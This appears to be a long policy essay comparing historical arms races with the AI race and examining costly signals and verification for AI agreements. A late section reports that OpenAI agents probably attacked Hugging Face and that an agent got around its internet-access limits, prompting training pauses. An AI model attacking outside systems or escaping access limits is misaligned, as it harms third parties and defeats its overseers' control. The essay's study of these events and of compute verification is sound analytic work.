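The fear that the winner of a race will end the competition for good is older than AI. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Historians now know fairly well what Germany could do, and what rivals could do in several later races, so it is possible to compare what leaders believed with the facts and see how they reacted to the truth.

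### The German bomb

Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, which the US Army took over in 1942. That year, German officials concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and continued only modest reactor research. The Americans didn't know this. An Allied team of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, followed the armies into Europe to find out. In Strasbourg in November 1944, it found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which showed that Germany had no bomb and not even a working reactor.

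American work on the bomb continued. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left at the end of 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up its bomb project. Few of his colleagues knew what the Alsos mission had found, but they all knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and they still tested the bomb in July. By then the government planned to use it against Japan, and some officials hoped it would give them leverage over the Soviet Union.

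Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project to illustrate the choice between safety and speed. Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. By their account, he privately urged the government to delay while the team did more calculations. The team showed that this was improbable, though some members worried until after the test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the preference for speed partly to uncertainty about German progress. That may explain the hurry in 1943, but it doesn't explain the test, which took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

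Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. His remark suggests that an accurate report on German progress in 1942 might have slowed the project, but he was speaking in hindsight and didn't run it. By late 1944 the US government had built the factories and had other uses for the weapon, so learning that Germany was far behind changed very little.

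### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Senior American officials knew a launch was coming, but the public had assumed that the United States was ahead. The launch showed everyone at once that it was not, and within a year Congress had created NASA and passed a law to fund more science teaching.

Part of the American adjustment was sensible, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* calls it necessary and overdue. The satellite showed that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, the SS-6, which could also carry a warhead to America, but it didn't show how many the Soviets had or would build. The SS-6 was a good launcher for satellites but an awkward weapon, because it could not be kept fueled for long.

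Sputnik fits the idea that learning that a rival is close speeds up a race. It is less clear that the space race made either side reckless. In 1967 a fire killed three American astronauts during a ground test, and a Soviet cosmonaut died when his spacecraft's parachute failed. Critics have blamed haste for both accidents, but early spaceflight would have been dangerous even without a rival.

### The missile gap

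After Sputnik, American officials estimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would have, and their figures fell for four years. The table combines the Arms Control Association's figures for 1957 with those from the CIA history *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) and the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), which the State Department has published.

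| When the agencies made the estimate | Date it referred to | Main estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 (CIA) | 500 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 |

Later analysis showed that the Soviet Union had 4 launchers in mid-1961. The February 1960 estimates were about 35 to 50 times too high. Even the September range was too high, perhaps partly because it allowed for launchers at the Soviet test site.

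The analysts had plenty of evidence that the Soviet Union was testing missiles, but none that it was deploying them. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated from American experience that building a force of 500 missiles could take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force replied that American spying was missing the evidence.

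These numbers reflected views about Soviet intentions. Inlow reported that the agencies' estimates differed mainly because they disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted its missiles for. The Air Force thought it wanted decisive superiority, while most of the other agencies thought it wanted a force large enough to deter an attack or strike first if war seemed imminent. In September 1961 the Air Force listed the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" as a reason to believe that it had many missiles. This reversed the pattern Yarhi-Milo found, in which agencies inferred intentions from weapons counts.

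The early estimates also described how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy if it tried, while the public worried about how many it would deploy. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. Senators suspected that officials had changed the measure to make the threat look smaller. The old figures may not have been absurd strictly as estimates of capability, but it was a mistake to treat them as forecasts.

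Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged that mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. In June 1959 a CIA paper accepted his claim of mass production as fact. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, had little incentive to question it, and neither did John F. Kennedy, who used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign.

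American intelligence on Soviet missiles improved in 1960 and 1961. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, which ended such flights over the country. In August an American satellite called Corona returned its first usable photographs. The next spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. By September 1961 American intelligence agencies had good coverage of just over half of the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to base ICBMs, and had positively identified three sites under construction. They forecast that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and it had 91.

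### What the photographs did to the build-up

Better information ended the fear that a large Soviet missile force could destroy America's bombers on the ground, but the American build-up continued. Two days after the September estimate, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, set out his recommendations in *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961), a memorandum in the National Security Archive. Smith's *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* lists what McNamara wanted to buy in the next budget, including 100 Minuteman missiles in protected silos, 50 mobile ones and six submarines armed with Polaris missiles.

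The armed services had asked for more, and Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's chief of staff, complained of cuts "substantially below Service recommended levels" in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961). McNamara had circulated his proposal on 29 August, before the final estimate, so the cuts can't simply be credited to the satellites. Earlier photographs and the lower June figures may still have influenced him.

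The photographs probably did more to weaken the case for later additions. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), the budget director, Kermit Gordon, told President Lyndon Johnson that the need for more than 950 Minutemen was questionable. The force settled at 1,000, and McNamara then planned to put several warheads on 400 of them. After discovering its lead, the United States showed some restraint in the number of missiles but came nowhere near halting its buildup.

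The Soviet Union, the weaker side, built much faster. A *Washington Post* column reported its weakness within days of the September 1961 estimate. In 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his lack of ICBMs. In October 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to an American estimate on The Black Vault, a website of declassified documents.

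Soviet engineers had also taken risks to catch up. In October 1960, a new type of ICBM exploded on its launch pad while crews, hurrying to meet a deadline, were working on it fully fuelled. The explosion killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and many others. Race models predict this kind of gamble from a laggard, although a single accident is weak evidence for a general pattern.

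McNamara later described this cycle in a 1967 speech, which the University of Toronto reproduces as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*. He warned that a heavy American missile defence would strongly motivate the Soviet Union to build enough new weapons to cancel it out. Race models such as that of Armstrong and colleagues leave out this response because they treat each team's capability as fixed. A team that is far behind in the model may give up, but it cannot build more to close the gap, as the Soviet Union could.

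### Iraq's weapons and the Soviet germ programme

Satellites could eventually count missiles because missiles need launch pads, railways and thousands of workers. Other weapons leave fewer traces. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear part. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

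Analysts had earlier made the opposite mistake and underestimated Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that its nuclear programme was much further along than anyone had thought. Those inspections ended in 1998, and many analysts then took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. Saddam Hussein had hidden weapons before, and he left some doubt partly to deter Iran, rather like the small state in Baliga and Sjöström's model of ambiguity. New inspectors arrived in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but this didn't change the decision to invade.

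Western governments made the opposite error with the Soviet biological weapons programme, which they underestimated. The Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but Western governments didn't grasp the size of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

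Some Soviet scientists also misjudged their rival, believing that America's offensive biological weapons programme continued in secret after President Richard Nixon ended it in 1969. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists cited the possibility that the United States would catch up as a reason to put performance ahead of safety. Like the Manhattan Project in its early years, the Soviet programme was racing against one that barely existed or had stopped.

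These failures limit premise 1, the claim that capabilities are much easier to estimate than intentions. A laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, and a few hundred litres of anthrax can be moved without a railway. In AI, data centres are hard to hide, like missile sites, because they are large and need a lot of power. Better training methods are easier to hide, like the germ programme, because a small team can develop them in an ordinary office. An advisor could be right to trust its count of a rival's chips and still be badly wrong about the rival's best model.

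### Reconnaissance satellites and war

The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested whether being able to see a rival's forces makes attacks less likely. They combined records of which countries had reconnaissance satellites with records of military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. They wrote for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that countries with these satellites were less likely to suffer a major attack. The result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

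Their explanation is that satellites make surprise harder. A country that can see an army gathering on its border can prepare, and the potential attacker knows this. The country being threatened also has less reason to strike first out of fear. Most spying stops working once the target learns about it, but a government can't easily hide its tank columns from a satellite, even when it knows when the satellite will pass. Both sides can therefore know that both are watching. A leader who gets a secret briefing from an AI advisor doesn't have this shared knowledge with the rival.

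The evidence doesn't prove that satellites caused the peace. Few countries had them, and most of those were rich and strong. If the measures of power missed some of that strength, its effect would be attributed to the satellites. The data also cover only about a decade of widely available commercial images, and they concern attacks, not arms races. The Soviet Union and the United States watched each other from orbit in the 1960s and 1970s while building thousands of warheads.

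Russia's attack on Ukraine shows another limit. In January 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication, that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine with a large invasion, but that satellites could show only what was happening, not why. Anyone could see the Russian troops, but President Vladimir Putin said that he wasn't preparing to invade, and many governments doubted that he would. Russia invaded about six weeks after the article appeared. The invasion doesn't refute a claim about how often attacks happen, and Gartzke and Early later pointed out that satellites were helping Ukraine prepare its defences. But in this case, nearly perfect information about Russia's army didn't settle the most important question, which was whether it would invade.

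### How people reacted to DeepSeek

In late January 2025, many Americans discovered that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was closer to its American rivals than they had thought. DeepSeek had released its R1 model on 20 January, and the model came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests of reasoning. A week after the release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

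Investors reacted first, and on 27 January Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. Many had read that DeepSeek trained its earlier V3 model for about $5.6 million, and concluded that AI would need fewer chips. DeepSeek had said when it published that figure in December that it covered only the final training run. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Nvidia's shares were back at a record high by the end of June.

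Officials and AI companies drew a different lesson from the same news. President Donald Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, which he said had to focus on competing to win. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the new competitor and promised to bring forward some releases. Within weeks, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta announced plans to spend more than $300 billion between them in 2025, mostly on data centres, though they had prepared much of this before R1's release. In China, Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, and Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years.

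DeepSeek also set off an argument about export controls. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost roughly fit the trend in AI costs. He concluded that the controls on chips mattered more than ever. Others concluded that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

Premise 3 predicts that news of a close rival makes racers more reckless. The reaction to DeepSeek included more talk of speed, but evidence of an effect on safety is harder to find. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is the kind of rule a racer would adopt after discovering that the race was close, but OpenAI also had American competitors and might have made the change without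 DeepSeek.

V3's test scores and training costs had been public for a month before the panic. As with Sputnik, specialists could have known the truth earlier. An AI advisor that had read DeepSeek's technical report in December could have told its leader that China was months behind, not years, which would have given the leader a month to think before investors and journalists demanded a response.

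### Two uses of the American lead

The gap looks much wider when measured by computing power. In April 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "very, very close". Blablová and Rahman replied in July that China's leading chip was about three times slower than Nvidia's and that Chinese factories could not make enough of it. Over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models the two examined had been trained on Western hardware. They expected China to remain at least one chip generation behind and at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade.

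Huang had a financial interest in the view that the race was close. He lobbied Trump to allow sales of the H20 chip to China, and warned that Nvidia stood to lose $5.5 billion. A close race supported his argument that America needed Chinese customers to stay ahead, much as estimates of a large Soviet missile force had supported the Air Force's case for more missiles. Huang may still be right, but a leader should weigh his estimate differently from one by someone with nothing to sell.

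People who accept that America is well ahead still disagree about what to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that America leads China and will keep doing so. His administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning, and he wants to protect the lead by moving fast. Amodei argued in April 2025 that a clear lead, protected by export controls, could let democratic countries use some of it to understand their AI systems before building much more powerful ones.

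Leaders can also choose which measure of the American lead to cite. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If China's stock doubled every nine months, it would need a little over two years to reach today's American level. But Epoch AI put the gap between the two countries' best models at about four months in May 2026. A leader who wants to slow down can cite the two years, and one who wants to speed up can cite the four months. An honest advisor would report both and explain that neither shows how long a pause would be safe.

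Rendall and colleagues argue for slowing down on different grounds. They think a country that races risks being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI altogether. They also think China doesn't yet appear bent on building superintelligence, which is a claim about intentions. They are sceptical of measured leads too, because AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often unreliable. Their scepticism seems too strong for computing power, which analysts can estimate to within a factor of two or three, but about right for unreleased models.

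### Whether a wide gap calms rivals

Race models predict that a leader with a wide, known lead can put safety ahead of speed. History only partly supports this. After 1961 American officials stopped fearing a surprise missile attack and eventually stopped adding to the Minuteman force, but they still built 1,000 missiles. The Manhattan Project didn't slow down after Alsos. In both cases the leader had reasons to continue that were unrelated to the rival's current strength, such as another war, pressure from its own armed forces or worries about what the rival would build next.

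None of these cases is a clean test of the models. In the models, the first team to finish wins and ends the race, so the leading team knows what it can gain from its lead. The missile race had no finish, and the United States had to consider the Soviet force of 1970 as well as that of 1961. An AI race might have a finish if one side gained a decisive advantage, but leaders who disagree about whether that is possible will also disagree about what a lead allows them to do.

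The laggard's response is the larger problem. Huawei's output of AI chips has grown quickly since Washington restricted China's access to Nvidia's. China would probably have built its own chips anyway, since its government has wanted a domestic industry for decades, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's. An American leader who learned of the sevenfold lead might reasonably order another month of safety tests, while a Chinese leader would probably order more chips.

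## How intentions can be shown or checked

If an American leader ordered another month of safety tests, Chinese officials would want to know why. The United States might be willing to give up part of its lead for safety, or a company might just need a month to repair a faulty model. A speech about caution couldn't settle the question, because a government with either motive could give one. A government can better show its intentions by making a sacrifice that a government with hostile plans would be unwilling to make, or by letting its rival check what it is doing.

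### Four kinds of costly signal

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a state can make a signal of its intentions costly. It can *tie its hands*, for example by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or *sink costs*, by spending something it won't get back whatever happens next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that the two differ in when the state bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later conduct. A state that ties its hands bears the cost later, and only if it breaks its word, while a state that sinks costs bears it immediately, whatever it does afterward. Quek named the other two combinations *installment costs*, which the state bears in the future whatever it does, and *reducible costs*, which it bears now but can partly recover by behaving as it promised.

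Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Toner's research institute, CSET, give examples of all four in AI:

| Signal | When the state or company pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing to account for how data centres use their chips |
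| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | An investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters. It pays for them at once, but they will reduce its losses if it goes to war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. A company that spends heavily on interpretable models might similarly recover some of the money by using them carefully to find faults sooner, but it would recover much less if it meant to ignore the faults.

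Many real signals combine several kinds of cost. Quek points out that when the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A government that opened an AI testing centre would also pay for the building once and for the staff every year.

In Quek's experiments, a small payment did not make sunk-cost, tied-hands or installment signals more credible than a free signal, but a large payment did. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were small. This suggests that most inexpensive gestures add little credibility. But Quek's main examples concern states that want to prove they would fight, and Yoder argues that peaceful aims are harder to prove.

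### Which signals tell rivals apart

Suppose a rival can't tell which of two states is benign and which is hostile. Being trusted is worth 3 to either state because it avoids a war or an arms race. The hostile state can gain another 10 by exploiting that trust later.

Suppose a state must pay up front to be trusted, for example by funding a large testing centre. A benign state will pay up to 3, while a hostile state will pay up to 13 because trust is worth that much to it. The rival learns nothing from a payment of 3 or less, since either state would make it. A payment of 8 would indicate hostility, since only the hostile state would find it worthwhile.

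Suppose the state instead accepts a penalty that applies only if it exploits the trust. The benign state never exploits the trust, so the penalty doesn't affect it. The hostile state gets 3 if it honors the trust and 13 minus the penalty if it exploits it, so it does better to honor the trust once the penalty exceeds 10.

The penalty still doesn't show the rival which kind of state it is facing, because both kinds accept it and both behave, but it makes the difference matter less. Patell and Guest prove versions of both results for a state that is about to gain an overwhelming advantage. They also find that a penalty can separate the two kinds when the hostile state is afraid to leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects its rival to catch up. In this example, if that fear lowers the hostile state's payoff by more than 3 and the penalty exceeds 13, the state is better off refusing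 the penalty, and its refusal shows that it is hostile.

A penalty's effect also depends on how likely the breach is to be noticed. If the chance is only 50%, the penalty has to exceed 20 to deter the hostile state. If the benign state has a 10% chance of being penalized 20 for something it didn't do, it loses 2 on average by accepting the arrangement, which leaves only 1 of the 3 it gains from being trusted. Reliable monitoring therefore makes cheating less attractive and lets honest states accept heavy penalties.

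A state can signal benign intentions by making a concession that would hurt a hostile state more. A benign state that admits inspectors might lose only a little privacy and convenience, while a hostile state would lose the secrecy it needs for a much larger gain. A rival can therefore learn more from an offer of inspection than from an expensive building, which would cost either kind of state the same.

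### Guarantees of American restraint

Patell and Guest look for penalties that would bind the United States even if AI made it far stronger than everyone else. A penalty that seems enormous today might seem trivial after such a shift in power. Damage to America's reputation would be an especially weak deterrent. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to punish the United States.

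Some of the proposed options need no new technology. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that describe how they want their AI systems to behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. The Defense Department could stop using a rule that lets it tell only a few members of Congress about its most secret programmes, at least for weapons developed with AI. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, and close the loopholes that let a president delay telling most members of its intelligence committees about covert action.

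Each of these measures would make aggression a little harder or more awkward. Some could also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that if Washington announced new rules for secret AI weapons, foreign governments might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

Their more speculative options come closer to the penalty in the example:

- *Escrow:* The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
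- *Active shields:* Weapons with built-in limits could fire only in response to an attack, so they would be useless for a first strike.
- *Automatic degradation:* A first strike could trigger a mechanism that locks or destroys important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a partly similar design, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

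Escrow is hard to design. A powerful enough America might take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same moment. The amount in escrow would also have to be small enough for Americans to accept but large enough to deter their government once AI had made it much richer. Patell and Guest speculate that historical artefacts might hold their value better because AI couldn't make more of them.

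The strongest option is a *foreclosure guarantee*, an action that removes the ability to attack. The United States might build only AI systems that couldn't design decisive weapons, or that would refuse to do so for anyone. A rival that believed this wouldn't need to judge American intentions. But developers don't yet know how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and someone with a model's parameters can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Even a harmless research system might make discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Foreign governments would also have to believe that the United States had no secret system.

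Patell and Guest conclude that it would be difficult to reassure rivals who were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and want to use it against them, though several policies combined with technical breakthroughs might be enough. They think restraint is much more feasible when rivals have a realistic degree of uncertainty about American power and aims. Better AI advisors could weaken that second conclusion. If an advisor showed Beijing that the United States was close to a decisive advantage, it would remove one of the doubts that made modest reassurances sufficient.

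### Checking conduct instead of reading minds

Verification lets a country check whether a rival could cheat undetected instead of judging whether it intends to. Suppose China's leaders promised not to train a very large model. Other countries could check whether China was able to train one without anybody noticing, which depends on chips, electricity and inspectors, whatever the leaders plan. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that if monitoring is good enough to catch cheating at once, neither side needs to trust the other, and it no longer matters whether one of them is hostile.

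Verification also reduces the confidence a leader in an assurance game needs in the rival before holding back. A leader who would discover a secret race within weeks has less to lose by holding back alone.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors would first have to establish which models, data and code a country's declared large clusters had used, and test whether these followed the rules. They would also have to check that the country was not running undeclared work in a known data centre or hiding chips elsewhere. The paper covers only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, so inspectors could ignore small projects.

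Hidden chips bring back the problems of estimating a rival's capabilities. Epoch AI's high estimate of the chips smuggled into China exceeds its low estimate by about sixteen times the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger. If China declared its chips tomorrow, an American advisor couldn't rule out that it had omitted enough for a large secret training run. Tracking new chips from the factory would help, but it wouldn't find those that had already disappeared.

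Verification also covers only the rules that negotiators write. Baker and colleagues caution that limiting the number of operations in a training run, or a model's score on a test, may not prevent the harm that worried the negotiators. A country could comply with every rule while looking for a dangerous method that the rules don't cover.

### Enough openness to check, but not enough to attack

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so seldom accept inspections that would save both of them money and danger. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. They can make a deal in which the first state doesn't arm and the second rewards it with concessions. If we ignore the effect of delay on payoffs, the first state will comply as long as

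(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in the current period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects the effort if it hasn't succeeded. *S* is the value the deal saves, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward. *G* is the gain from having the new weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying to get it. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward the cheating state expects to lose, either because it gets caught or because its new weapon becomes obvious.

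Suppose that *S* is 5, *G* is 20 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 20% chance of success, the watching state needs at least a 50% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 25%, the watching state needs a 73% chance of detecting it. Countries that can build something dangerous quickly therefore need closer watching, and AI could add to this need by making many kinds of research faster.

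Inspections would raise the chance of detecting cheating on an arms deal, but inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable or recruit spies. The watching state may then prefer to attack or out-build its rival instead of honouring the deal. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to detect cheating without revealing so much that they become unsafe. Suppose a deal requires a 50% chance of detection. If inspections become too revealing at 70%, any level between the two will work. If they become too revealing at 40%, the states can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

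Coe and Vaynman found a trade-off between verifying arms limits and protecting a state's security in three different settings. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s because its government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses. The powers did limit large warships, which they could count through ordinary spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

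Some of this evidence is hard to interpret because a government that wants weapons can also call inspectors spies as an excuse. The Iraqi case is more persuasive because Iraq no longer had the weapons, although it planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. That shows how important these cases were, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

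They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because ships are large and look unlike civilian vessels. AI falls between the two. Data centres are large too, and analysts already estimate their size from satellite photographs, so rivals might agree to limit the power capacity of AI campuses without letting inspectors in. An agreement on what the chips do would be harder to check from outside, since the same machines can train a dangerous model and answer customers' questions.

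Inspectors allowed inside a facility could see secrets worth stealing. Coe and Vaynman predict that openness is safer for states with a free press and civilian-owned facilities, which describes the United States better than China. But an American laboratory's most valuable secrets are its models and training methods, which an inspector would want to examine. A rival that obtained them could catch up, and in some models of races, a laggard that catches up becomes more dangerous.

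Political change can make states more willing to take these risks. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes or social unrest make states less certain about each other and can lead them to sign agreements. States that had relied on informal understandings choose agreements with light monitoring as a hedge, while those that had expected deception risk an agreement with intensive inspections. So the type shift problem, which weakens promises, may sometimes encourage governments to replace them with treaties.

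### How far the technology has come

Much of the engineering proposed in 2025 and 2026 aims to reduce the trade-off by confirming that a country is complying without revealing anything else. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Each could in principle provide evidence on its own, so a country that cheated would have to defeat several at once.

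Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues think that a determined state could probably get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Many of the devices needed for these methods don't yet exist, and others have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

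The simplest checks are the closest to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that countries could jointly monitor the entrances of data centres in less than two years, using fences and cameras that mostly exist already. Soviet and American inspectors monitored missile factories in a similar way. Monitoring entrances would show whether chips were entering or leaving a known site, but not what they were being used for.

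Several proposals would check the work that computing clusters do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with continuous inspections at declared clusters, where inspectors could rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also restrict the speed of connections between chips, because large training runs need faster connections than serving users does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records the traffic entering and leaving a cluster in a way both sides could trust. The recordings would be raw evidence, and inspectors would still need other methods to establish what the cluster had computed.

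AI chips could also produce a sealed record of their work, which would let a developer prove something about a training run without showing anyone the model or the data. Nvidia's H100 already has security features of this kind, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using them to verify a treaty still requires research and development. The rival would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and American and Chinese inspectors might reasonably doubt certificates from chips made in each other's countries.

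Computation uses electricity, so inspectors could look for undeclared work with power meters, but meters alone may miss much of it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much work a cheat could hide from meters on Nvidia's A100 chips, measured as a share of the declared machine's capacity. In the worst case, the power readings were consistent with hidden work equal to 116% of capacity, so they set no useful limit. With the schedule the researchers devised, a cheat could hide at least 41%. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known operating conditions, the figure fell to 5.9% in the most restricted case.

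Suppose a forbidden training run would occupy an entire campus for six months. If the owner could secretly use 41% of the campus's capacity, the run would take about 15 months. At 5.9% it would take about eight and a half years, although ten such campuses together could finish it in ten months. The 5.9% figure would therefore protect an agreement only if inspectors covered nearly all of a country's large sites. The A100 is also an old chip, and the results could differ for the chips that companies now buy.

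*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to enforce a limit on computing power but deliberately leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. Those may be the hardest to overcome, since the companies that own the data centres would have to admit foreigners or let them install equipment.

Nuclear inspectors could measure something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. No comparable measurement reveals a harmful AI model before it does harm. Chips and electricity are physical, though, so inspectors might eventually verify a limit on computing power even if nobody could verify that a model was safe.

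### What the signals of 2026 were worth

Without inspections, rivals in 2026 had to interpret what companies and governments did voluntarily. OpenAI's pauses were the most visible of these actions. In July, OpenAI found that a group of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August.

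In September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

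The pauses delayed OpenAI's work and probably reduced its revenue. Two weeks is about a ninth of the four-month lead that Epoch AI estimated in May for American models over Chinese ones. But continuing might have harmed the company more if an escaped agent had caused another break-in and a lawsuit, so a reckless company might also have paused. If 80% of careful companies and 60% of reckless ones would have paused, a rival that initially saw a 50% chance that OpenAI was careful should now see a 57% chance.

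OpenAI and Anthropic also paused because of failures in their own systems. The pauses show that the companies will sometimes stop when a model misbehaves, but not whether they would stop under an agreement while their models were working well. A rival could more easily confirm that a model hadn't been released than that a training run had stopped.

The second signal came in September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for others. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). The announcement made it slightly harder for the companies to back out, since journalists and staff could notice if no evaluators arrived. But in February Anthropic had dropped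 an earlier promise to pause, so a rival had reason to discount a new one.

The arrangement would demand more of companies, and reveal more about their intentions, once evaluators were at work and could publish what they found. The evaluators would see secrets every day, and a company planning something reckless would have more to fear from them than a careful one. American competitors might learn a good deal from the reports, but Chinese officials would probably learn less because they would have to trust evaluators whom American companies had chosen.

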